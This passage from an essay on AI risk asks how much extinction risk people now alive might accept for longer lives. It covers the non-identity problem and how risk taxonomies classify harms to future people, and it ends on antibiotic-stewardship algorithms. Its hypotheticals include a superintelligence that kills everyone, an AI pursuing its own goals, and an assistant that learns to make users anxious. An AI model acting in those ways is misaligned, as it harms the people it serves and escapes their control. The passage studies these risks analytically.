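7 ÷ (ρ − *b* + *m*) − 1 ÷ (ρ − *b* + *m* + *g*)

where ρ is the discount rate, *b* the birth rate and *m* the death rate. Jones sets ρ − *b* at 1 per cent and *m* at 1 per cent, which gives people 100 years of life on average. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and welfare comes to 325. With AI, growth is 10 per cent and welfare comes to about 342. The gamble pays if the chance of survival times 342 is more than 325, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years, welfare rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent.

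| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 per cent only to 7.1 per cent, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives do not lose value in this way, and Jones points out that they can be measured in the same units as the risk of extinction, since both change how long people can expect to live.

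Jones's planner counts people born later, through the birth rate *b*, but at a discount. Only the difference between the discount rate ρ and *b* affects the result. A difference of 1 per cent could come from a planner who counts births at 1 per cent a year and discounts at 2 per cent, or from one who ignores births and discounts at 1 per cent. The table therefore also shows what a planner who served only the living would accept.

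### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) deliberately leaves future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might either kill them all or cure ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

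In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a remaining life of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. The 1,400 years replace the 40 and are not added to them, though adding them would barely change the answer.

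The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom calculates that if a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. In his later models he discounts future years, assumes that life is better after a successful launch, and gives each extra year less value for someone who already expects many. The last three rows below apply his middle settings for these assumptions to the simple choice between launching now and never launching.

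| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years become 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 years become 60 | 33% |
| 40 years become 1,400, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years matter less and less | 61% |

These limits are still far above most of Jones's, mainly because Bostrom assumes much longer lives. Changing the lifespan in Jones's model from 200 to 1,400 years raises his limit at a γ of 2 from 29 to about 50 per cent.

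The choice between launching now and never launching is also unrealistic, because people could wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose their work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, without discounting, people now alive do best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in the meantime, and most of them would have survived the launch. If the risk began at 50 per cent, people would wait about nine years. If safety work cut the risk by only 5 per cent a year, they would launch at about 32 per cent.

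Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He cautions that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Nobody controls the timing, and an attempt to impose a pause could drive the work underground, or the pause could become permanent.

An AI could not give everyone alive their preferred launch date, because people's preferred dates differ. In the same model, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with 8 years left would launch at a risk of about 54 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to about 13 per cent. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, since the poor have more to gain from growth. So even an AI that served only the living would need a rule for weighing their interests.

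### Which AI is faithful

The main danger in both papers is a misaligned AI. Jones considers a superintelligence whose values conflict with human values, and Bostrom considers the chance that AI causes human extinction. If the gamble fails in this way, the AI that kills everyone has not done what anybody wanted, but the decision to launch it at that level of risk served the people alive at the time.

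Suppose people first ask a faithful AI adviser whether to launch a new system. It truthfully tells them that the risk is 19 per cent and that they would lose more years of life by waiting than they would gain. They launch the system, and it kills everyone. By the test applied earlier, misalignment caused the deaths, because a faithful new system would have killed nobody. But a more faithful adviser would have given the same advice. As in Grace's story, the disaster required both the AI and the people who accepted it.

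Making the new system safer reduces the danger if people are going to launch it anyway, but may not help if the risk was what had stopped them. Suppose the living would refuse a 60 per cent risk of extinction but accept 30 per cent. Research that halves the risk would then lead them to launch a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing extinction. Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that, for a similar reason, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. People who mainly value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

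The conflict can arise even when an AI is aligned. Suppose a faithful medical AI designs a treatment that gives everyone 1,400 healthy years but has a 30 per cent chance of making everyone infertile. People who wanted no more children, and cared about nobody born later, would gladly take it. If no child were ever born again, the AI would still have done exactly what they asked.

### Counting people born later

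Future people can change the answer a great deal. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size. That is a million years of future life for each person now alive. If every year counts equally, and a successful launch leaves those future years unchanged, the simple condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + 1,000,000) > 40 + 1,000,000

and the acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. People don't have to be that impartial for it to fall a long way. If they count a future person's year at a hundredth of their own, the limit is about 12 per cent. At a thousandth, it is about 57 per cent.

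A faithful AI would give future people whatever weight the living gave them, so Bostrom's figures show what it would do only if that weight were zero. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people's real preferences are quite different. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, such as a grandmother who would accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but only about those already alive. Häggström cares about future generations too, and he expects the average person to reject even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though this would protect future people only as far as that majority cared about them.

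Häggström's objection about preferences is a good reason not to treat *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a guide to what living people want, but it is less damaging to the paper as a study of one set of interests. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left that out to limit the paper's length. He has also said that he would not endorse the paper's narrower standpoint all things considered.

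Future people would also favour a longer wait. A living person who dies of old age during the delay loses the chance of a much longer life, but future people lose little unless something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work again cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait until the risk from AI was just under 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that would take about 38 years instead of nine. By Bostrom's figures, about 61 per cent of people now alive would die in that time, so the living have a serious complaint of their own against such a long delay.

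Counting future people does not always make a planner more cautious. Jones finds that if AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent. In a simpler example, the number of births each year stays the same and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, so twice as many people are alive at any time, for ever. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve this.

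This result depends on the world having room for twice as many people. If births fell by half as lives doubled, the population would stay the same, and a planner who counted only total years of life would see no gain from longer lives. Jones also compares adoption with never adopting. A planner who could wait for a safer system would usually wait, because a few decades' delay would lose very little of a benefit that lasts for ever.

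Both papers also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that the two are the same for an individual, who has a 10 per cent chance of dying either way, but that many people feel extinction is worse. The two also differ greatly for people born later, because if a tenth of humanity dies, the rest can still have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody to have them. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves this out, since a patient's descendants usually survive her death.

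### Who is worse off?

The argument so far has assumed that a choice made today can make future people worse off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit did much to show why this assumption is hard to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, each person's existence very probably depends on exactly when they were conceived, because a slight delay would have brought together a different egg and sperm. Large policy changes therefore lead to different people being born. Likewise, few people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented the railway.

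In one of Parfit's examples, a community can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But if the community had conserved, different people would have been born instead of those who live in the worse times. If the lives of those in the worse times are still worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off. Yet the choice seems plainly wrong. This is the non-identity problem, and it also applies to a drained aquifer or Bob's coolant. In the example of the 100 firms, future people's loss of 3,000 can only mean that the people who will exist would have 3,000 less than the people who would otherwise have existed.

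The problem arises from the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit summed up as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Bostrom's standpoint is narrower because he counts only people who already exist. The general intuition covers anyone who will ever exist, but Parfit's example still has no victim under it.

Some philosophers keep the intuition and accept that such choices are not wrong. David Boonin argues that they seem wrong only because somebody has usually made people with hard lives worse off, and we easily forget that these cases are different. An objection in the encyclopedia is that philosophers have kept the difference clearly in mind since Parfit and still think the community acted wrongly.

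Even on Boonin's view, it can be wrong to harm people who would have existed anyway. David Heyd, who also accepts the intuition, gives the example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. This may not make things worse for that child, who might not otherwise have existed, but it can injure a neighbour's child. Similarly, a coolant that did its damage within 70 years would hurt many people who are already alive. After 300 years, almost everyone's existence would depend on earlier choices.

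Other philosophers give up the intuition and judge outcomes impersonally, without asking whether they are worse for any particular person. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. It implies that using up the resources is wrong, because the people who would have lived under conservation would have been better off. It also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The average view avoids this conclusion, but it implies that having a very happy child is wrong if everyone else is happier still. Pluralist views give weight both to harming particular people and to the overall outcome, though according to the encyclopedia, nobody has said exactly how to balance the two.

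Two less sweeping answers also deal with the community that uses up its resources. The first is that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. The second is that an act can wrong someone without making them worse off overall. In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple sign a contract to have a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child would not exist without the contract and has a life worth living, but the couple have surely wronged it.

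### Whether the outcome is a catastrophe

These answers lead to different judgments about two outcomes. In one, a launch fails and kills everyone. In the other, nobody dies and everyone in a society in 2300 has a life worth living, but an empty aquifer leaves them much worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived there.

| View | Launch kills everyone | Empty aquifer in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
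| Only people now alive count | Catastrophe for the living | No harm |
| An outcome is bad only if it is worse for someone | Catastrophe for the living | No harm |
| Compare people one for one | Catastrophe for the living | Catastrophe |
| People can suffer a wrong without being worse off | Catastrophe for the living | A wrong to the whole society |
| Add up everyone's wellbeing | Catastrophe for the living, and a far larger loss of future lives | Catastrophe |

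On every view, the deaths of eight billion people are a catastrophe. Launching could still have been the right choice, just as choosing surgery can be right even if the patient dies. The views differ over whether extinction is worse because it prevents later people from being born. The total view implies that it is, as long as their lives would have been good. The average view implies this only if they would have been better off than the average person who had already lived. If the loss of these future people does not matter, Bostrom's standpoint leaves out much less than Häggström thinks.

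The aquifer case is easier because a society will exist in 2300 either way. To call the loss of the aquifer a catastrophe, we need only accept that it is much worse if the people alive then lack water than if the same number of different people have it. We don't have to decide whether it is good to create extra people. The same applies to Bob's coolant and the oil companies' emissions, provided that about as many people will live in either case. It seems reasonable to call such damage a catastrophe if it is large enough, even though its victims would not otherwise have existed.

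## How risk taxonomies classify these cases

Researchers sort AI risks using taxonomies, which list types of risk and usually give rules for telling them apart. Most have a clear place for an AI that disobeys and for a user who wants to hurt people. It is harder to place an obedient AI whose owner knows about the harm, doesn't want it, and goes ahead anyway, so people who agree that an empty aquifer is a catastrophe can still disagree about what kind of AI risk it is.

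Five cases from earlier sections show the difficulty:

- Bob's strategy AI, which has goals of its own and ends up with the future
- the faithful AI that finds Bob a leaking coolant
- the 100 firms, if their faithful AIs use up groundwater that later people will need
- the oil companies that use AI to extract more oil
- the superintelligence that people now alive launch at a risk they accept, and that kills everyone

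### Who wanted the harm

Grace told Bob's story to test a common division of AI risks into misuse, misalignment and accident. Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its human creators did not. In an accident, an error causes an outcome that the people in power didn't want.

Misalignment, misuse and accident all partly fit Bob's purchase of the AI with its own goals. The AI's values win, which is misalignment. Bob knew what was coming and preferred it to a struggling business, which sounds to Grace like misuse. The lawmakers may have left the choice to him by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from many interacting choices, so it may not make sense to trace a disaster to one party's values.

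In the coolant case, the AI isn't seeking anything for itself, and nobody makes an error, because the AI tells Bob about the damage before he agrees. That leaves misuse, which fits only if wanting an outcome includes knowingly accepting it, since Bob would have been just as happy with a harmless gas at the same price. The groundwater and extra oil cases are misuse on the same condition. But this broader definition makes the category very large. A haulier who knows that diesel warms the climate would be misusing his lorries, and "misuse" would no longer single out people who use a technology to hurt someone.

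The failed launch is a case of misalignment, because the AI killed people who wanted to live. That label leaves out the people who accepted the risk. They didn't want to die, and if they worked out the odds correctly, they didn't make an error.

### Who built the system

To sort harms by who is accountable for them, Critch and Russell borrow a method in *TASRA* from safety engineers, who look for possible failures by working through a tree of conditions that covers every case. Their tree starts from any AI harm on the scale of a society and has five questions:

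1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is "diffusion of responsibility", which they compare to a tragedy of the commons.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected". In one of their stories, a company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the text leaks.
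3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn, for example, that users approve of its suggestions more often when it makes them anxious.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the case is "willful indifference", in which creators allow pollution, resource depletion or other damage as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
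5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

All five questions are about the people who created the technology, and Bob only bought it, so classifying the coolant case means asking about his supplier. If several companies developed the AI and nobody was mainly accountable, the case is diffusion of responsibility. If one company developed it and foresaw the damage, the case is willful indifference. If that company expected a big but harmless product, the harm is worse than expected, and if it thought it was selling a minor office tool, the harm is bigger than expected. The classification would be the same even if the AI had hidden the damage from Bob.

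One fix is to count the people who decide to use a technology among its creators. Critch and Russell partly do this, since their description of diffuse responsibility mentions use as well as creation. On that reading, the case would count as willful indifference if a single Bob did all the damage, and as diffusion of responsibility if a million Bobs did it.

Critch and Russell put the production web under diffusion of responsibility, and the 100 firms that drain the groundwater belong there too. If one company had written the software and owned all 100 firms, the case would fall under willful indifference, although people born later would lose just as much. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, who would have to deal with only one company in the second case.

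Oil extraction is hard to classify because Critch and Russell's decision tree covers harm on the scale of a society, and a single contract does too little. Even if Exxon got all the barrels it hoped for, they would add about 0.02 per cent to the world's emissions. The whole industry's use of AI might do enough harm, but because it involves many suppliers, the case would be classified as diffusion of responsibility, even though Critch and Russell give pollution as an example of willful indifference.

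In Critch and Russell's story about willful indifference, the people harmed are a company's own users, not absent parties. The company in *TASRA*, X-corp, lets software try out small changes to its product to attract more users. The software learns to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Worried employees complain, and one of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't interpret the system and find no fault. Critch and Russell suggest that companies should keep accounts of how they affect their users' wellbeing, and that AI systems should be easier to interpret. Neither measure would do much about the coolant, because Bob's customers are well and his AI already explains everything.

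If one laboratory builds the superintelligence, the failed launch also counts as willful indifference, since the laboratory foresaw the risk and meant no harm. The label is odd because the people there were risking their own lives and were indifferent, if at all, only to people not yet born.

Critch and Krueger drew a similar tree in 2020, but only for AI that transforms the world in ways humanity can neither stop nor survive. They call such AI misaligned because it is incompatible with human survival, whatever its principal wanted. Their first question is again whether one team was mainly responsible. If not, they classify the cause as uncoordinated development. For example, one group might release a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it, creating a danger that neither group built alone. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries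 that keep emitting carbon because each benefits from doing so, and they warn that "AI pollution" could build up in the same way.

If one team was responsible, the remaining questions are whether it failed to foresee that the AI would be unstoppable, whether it failed to foresee that the AI would be misaligned, and whether the AI was released against the team's wishes. If the answer to all three is no, the team released the AI on purpose, and Critch and Krueger suggest indifference, malice or confusion as possible reasons. The failed launch fits this scheme badly because its creators knew of a 19 per cent chance of misalignment, so neither yes nor no is a good answer to whether they foresaw it. The suggested reasons also don't describe people who weighed the odds and thought the gamble worthwhile.

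The coolant, groundwater and oil cases fall outside this tree because humanity survives them. Critch and Krueger leave out catastrophes short of extinction, futures in which people survive without flourishing, and dangerous technologies that AI helps people invent, which could include the coolant. They wanted to focus on an outcome that nearly everyone agrees is bad, and they say that leaving a risk out implies nothing about its importance.

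Risk taxonomies list some social conditions that make extinction more likely. In one, AI systems have taken over so much of the economy that most people have "no power to bid" for the survival of their species, a power that people not yet born have never had.

### Whether one person could have prevented it

Analysts usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and look at the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a user's malicious act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, propose also looking at the structure of the situation, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape what people do. They give the example of Europe's railways in 1914. According to one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war even though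 the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

One question Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask about a new technology is whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, as the coolant does. They also suggest that a problem is structural if the risk would stay about the same when any one person behaved differently. Bob's case meets this test when he is one of a million owners. The case of an owner who did all the damage himself would not, even if he faced the same prices and laws. It might instead be misuse, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe define as unethical use, though they say malicious use is the clearest kind.

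"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" presents structure as an additional way of looking at a case, so the same event can be an accident and have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. In Grace's original story, too, an AI with its own goals does the damage, but competition gives Bob a reason to buy it.

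Zwetsloot and Dafoe are somewhat hopeful because structural risks are often shared. Rivals can all gain by dealing with a common danger, as with the treaty that limited missile defences and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The firms that drain the groundwater share no such danger, although their case is as structural as an arms race.

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, turned structural risk into one of four categories. Their subject is severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. They define the categories as follows:

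- *Misuse*: the user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm that the developer didn't intend, without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

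The first three definitions depend on what the developer intended, so the coolant case is classified by the intentions of a developer who never met Bob. If the developer forbids climate damage, Bob is misusing the AI. If the developer doesn't mind, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment, and it isn't a mistake because the AI knew what the gas would do. If a million owners cause the damage together, it is a structural risk. But if one huge company causes all of it with an AI built for the purpose, the case fits none of the four categories. It isn't structural, because the company could have prevented the damage by acting differently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive.

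Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of the paper's scope. They argue that ordinary testing should prevent most severe mistakes. Structural risks are a much larger group, often need separate solutions, and are hard for an AI developer to address because they call for new norms or institutions. This scope is sensible for an engineering paper, but it includes only two of the five cases, Grace's original story and the failed launch. Shah and colleagues add that some of their technical work would still help with the others, because governments have more ways to regulate what a model does if developers can train it towards any target.

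### What the catalogues include

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing taxonomies into a database kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After an update in March 2025, the database held 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. It classifies each risk by cause and by subject.

The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A harm, including a known side effect, is intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Bob expected the warming, so he caused it intentionally, whether or not he wanted it. However, a terrorist who uses an AI to design a weapon gets the same classification as Bob: human, intentional, after deployment.

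The subject scheme has 24 subdomains, and none specifically covers people not yet born. "Environmental harm" covers the electricity that data centres use and the materials and carbon that go into AI hardware, so it includes the power that Exxon's software uses but not the oil that the software finds. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers and states racing to build or deploy AI, but not farms or factories competing for water. The nearest fit for the coolant, the groundwater and the oil is "governance failure", which means rules and oversight have not kept up with AI.

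These gaps partly reflect the literature, because Slattery and colleagues built their categories from existing documents. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48 per cent of the documents they reviewed, environmental harm in 38 per cent and governance failure in 30 per cent. Individual entries can be broader than the headings. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a document may omit a subject simply because its writer was interested in something else.

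The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Grace's original story and the failed launch belong under malfunctions, which include loss of control. The coolant, groundwater and oil cases would have to be systemic, but the part on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy. The production web might come under human autonomy, since people in it gradually lose their say over the economy. The groundwater case does not fit there, because an AI that drains an aquifer as its owner wishes leaves the owner's autonomy intact.

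### Whose interests count

LaCroix uses a broad definition of misalignment with three axes. A system is misaligned on the objectives axis when the goal its developers give it differs from what they want. Predictive policing software, for instance, is meant to help reduce crime but learns from arrest records, which mostly show where police officers have been. A system is misaligned on the information axis when people can't see or check what it is doing, and on the principals axis when it serves some people at the expense of others.

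He divides principals into shareholders, who include developers, owners, users and even regulators, and stakeholders, who are the people a system affects. His examples of stakeholders are individuals, communities and the wider public, and his definition doesn't exclude people born later.

A system can do well on two axes and fail on the third. The coolant AI wants what Bob wants and tells him everything, but it fails on the principals axis because it serves him at the expense of people who will live 300 years from now. The groundwater and oil cases are also failures on that axis. The failed launch is mainly a failure on the objectives axis, since the AI ended up serving nobody. The faithful adviser that recommended the launch failed on the principals axis because it left out people not yet born.

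The table shows how each scheme classifies the five cases, assuming that the first four involve many owners and that one laboratory builds the superintelligence.

| Taxonomy | Bob's AI has its own goals | Bob's coolant | Firms drain groundwater | AI finds more oil | Launch kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Misuse and misalignment, perhaps also accident | Misuse, if accepting harm counts | Misuse, if accepting harm counts | Misuse, if accepting harm counts | Misalignment |
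| *TASRA* | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference if one supplier knew | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference if one supplier knew | Diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Willful indifference |
| Critch and Krueger | Uncoordinated development, if humanity dies out | Outside the tree | Outside the tree | Outside the tree | Unclear |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with a structural cause | Structural | Structural | Structural | Accident |
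| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Structural | Structural | Structural | Misalignment |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | AI, intentional | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | AI, intentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, by subject | AI pursuing its own goals | Governance failure | Governance failure | Governance failure | AI pursuing its own goals |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control | No heading | No heading | No heading | Loss of control |
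| LaCroix | Objectives and principals | Principals | Principals | Principals | Objectives |

The three middle columns are nearly identical, and they would hardly change if the losses fell on the firms themselves instead of on people born later. The groundwater case would still be classified as structural, as a diffusion of responsibility, and as human and intentional. LaCroix's label would also stay the same, since each AI would serve its own owner at the expense of the other 99. Yet the firms have a reason to agree on a limit only when they bear the losses themselves. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore also has to ask whether the people who will bear the losses can take part in a bargain.

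### What depends on the label

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the label given to a case affects whom people expect to act. If the case looks like misuse, people try to change a malicious user's motives or take away his access. If it looks like an accident, they want more careful engineers. If it looks structural, they seek rules that change many people's behaviour at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also consult historians and social scientists, who study how wars and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them.

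Measures against misuse would probably not stop Bob. Shah and colleagues propose testing AI models for dangerous abilities, restricting those abilities to approved customers and monitoring how people use them. As the owner of a chain of cold-storage warehouses, Bob would have no trouble getting approval, and few testers would think it dangerous for an AI to find a cheap refrigerant.

Calling the case structural can understate Bob's blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, wrote that people often use "accident" to assign blame. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That seems fair to a firm that would go bankrupt if it held back alone, but it is too generous to an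 owner who could easily afford a safer gas and doesn't bother. Another commenter suggested that negligent disasters nobody intended might sit between accident and misuse. Bob's coolant belongs somewhere near that category, though negligent people have usually failed to find out about a danger, whereas Bob knew about it.

Critch and Russell want to address diffuse responsibility with regulation like that for food. A little lead in each meal does no noticeable harm, but over years it damages people's minds, so regulators test food instead of relying on consumers to complain. This is a good model for harm that builds up slowly. They also propose institutions that would monitor how the world's computing systems interact. These institutions might detect a production web as it formed, but they would not detect a falling water table unless somebody also measured the water.

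Whether AI researchers study a case can also depend on its label. The essay *What we're missing* argues that structural risks deserve more attention alongside misalignment and misuse, and the DeepMind paper's scope is one example of the imbalance. A case with no place in an AI taxonomy may still have a large literature in another field. Economists have more to offer on Bob's coolant than most writers on AI risk, though they may pay less attention to what AI adds, such as a much faster search for profitable schemes that no law forbids.

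### Does "alignment" already cover these harms?

If alignment means serving everyone a system affects, the coolant AI is a case of misalignment. Customers who hear that an AI is aligned will probably assume that it is safe, and a company that means only "obedient" can benefit from the confusion. A practical advantage of the broad definition is that Bob's supplier could not call its product aligned while the product warmed the planet for Bob's benefit.

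LaCroix also has a good argument against treating the narrow definition as neutral. Any claim that a system is aligned has to specify a principal, and writers choose different ones. Grace contrasts the AI's wishes with those of its human creators, Shah and colleagues refer to the developer, and the test in earlier sections refers to the owner. If a developer forbids climate damage, the coolant AI is aligned with Bob but misaligned with the developer.

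Under the broad definition, almost every useful system is misaligned with somebody, because people want conflicting things. An AI that helps a baker attract customers, for example, harms the baker across the street. LaCroix accepts this. He thinks complete alignment with everyone is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems, and that talk of "solving" the alignment problem is a mistake. He would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. These are good questions, but the word "misaligned" applies to both the coolant and the bakery, and only the answers distinguish them.

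LaCroix argues that when goals are sufficiently complex, we can't measure the gap between a system's goal and what people really want. If we could, he reasons, we could use that measure to give the system a better goal. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a system is aligned enough by deciding how much harm to accept, as people already do with pollution.

A broad definition of "aligned" can also hide a danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They think a technique could in principle make AI more aligned without making misuse more likely, but that good governance also seems essential. Their warning makes sense only if an aligned AI can help someone do terrible things. If "aligned" already means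 good for everybody, we can't use the word to describe this danger, even though the danger still exists. The broad definition would also obscure the earlier point that Bob would be more willing to buy an AI he could trust.

Shah and colleagues openly define alignment narrowly. They note that many writers include failures among several people and several AI systems under alignment, and they move most of these to structural risk. This makes it clear which problems their techniques address, but a reader who sees only the chapters on misalignment and misuse may think little else could go wrong.

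Counting future people as principals raises a further difficulty, because most of LaCroix's suggestions for improving matters on the principals axis require the affected people to exist already. He suggests public consultation, stakeholder representation, democratic oversight and letting affected people take part in design. He also considers the view that people who disagree about values could agree on a fair procedure for choosing a system's goals. He replies that the goals could still be badly specified, that people might still be unable to check the system, and that powerful groups would have more influence over the procedure. A simpler objection applies to future people, which is that nobody can ask them to agree to the procedure. Which people are born may also depend on what the system does, so its principals would not be a fixed group whose wishes somebody could find out.

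The narrow definition is still better for working out what caused a disaster, while the broad one is a useful reminder that obedience can hurt people. Writers can avoid much of the dispute by always saying whom a system is aligned with. For example, both sides can accept that the coolant AI is aligned with Bob but not with the people who will live with the gas.

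## Putting future people into the system's objective

The AI in the coolant case harmed people born later because it pursued only what Bob wanted. A developer could instead build a system that also counts those people's losses. Antibiotics are a good test of this idea, because researchers have already written software that weighs one patient's need for a drug today against the needs of later patients.

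### Today's patient and later ones

An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in an infection, but any resistant ones survive and multiply. The more doctors prescribe an antibiotic, the less likely it is to work for later patients, many of whom are not yet born. Once the drug's patent expires, nobody owns its effectiveness, which makes it a commons like the groundwater.

*abx_amr_simulator* (Lee and Blumberg, 2026) cites an estimate that resistant infections played a part in 4.95 million deaths in 2019. The Global Burden of Disease project put the number at 4.71 million for 2021. It estimated that 1.14 million of these people would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs, and forecast that such deaths would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. The O'Neill Review on Antimicrobial Resistance made a better-known projection of 10 million deaths a year by then, which now looks too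 high.

Doctors usually have to prescribe antibiotics before they know which ones will work, because a laboratory needs several days to grow and test the bacteria. A broad-spectrum drug kills more kinds of bacteria than a narrow one, so it is more likely to help. But heavy use of broad-spectrum drugs spreads resistance to the medicines that doctors need when others fail.

According to *A game theoretic approach*, most medical decision-making considers only the patient under treatment and ignores the effect on later ones. Suppose that treating a real bacterial infection does a patient 20 units of good, and treating someone who doesn't have one does 1 unit of harm through side effects. If *p* is the chance that the infection is bacterial, treatment helps the patient on average when

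20*p* > 1 − *p*

or when *p* is above about 5 per cent. Now suppose that each course of treatment also costs later patients 3 units by spreading resistance. A doctor who counted that cost in full would treat only when 20*p* > (1 − *p*) + 3, or when *p* is above about 19 per cent. A doctor who ignores it will also treat everyone between 5 and 19 per cent.

### An algorithm that spares second-line drugs

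In *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020) studied how to treat uncomplicated urinary tract infections, which half of all women get at some point. American guidelines recommend two narrow drugs as first-line treatment and two broader ones, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin, as second-line treatment. The researchers trained models on records from two Boston hospitals to estimate how likely each drug is to work. Their algorithm recommends the narrowest drug that the models predict will be effective.

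The researchers tested the algorithm on the records of 3,629 patients from 2014 to 2016. A laboratory had tested the bacteria against all four drugs, so the researchers could check whether each recommended drug would have worked. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*, the algorithm chose second-line drugs for 11 per cent of infections, 67 per cent less often than the doctors had. In 9.8 per cent of cases it chose a drug that the bacteria resisted, 18 per cent less often than the doctors had.

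So patients would have done better on average, and the second-line drugs would have stayed effective for longer. Kanjilal and colleagues found 1,157 cases in which the doctor chose a second-line drug and the algorithm a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked in 1,066 of them. But in the other 91, the bacteria were resistant to it, and some of these patients were probably better off with their doctor's choice.

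A companion paper makes the trade-off explicit. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, score each drug by

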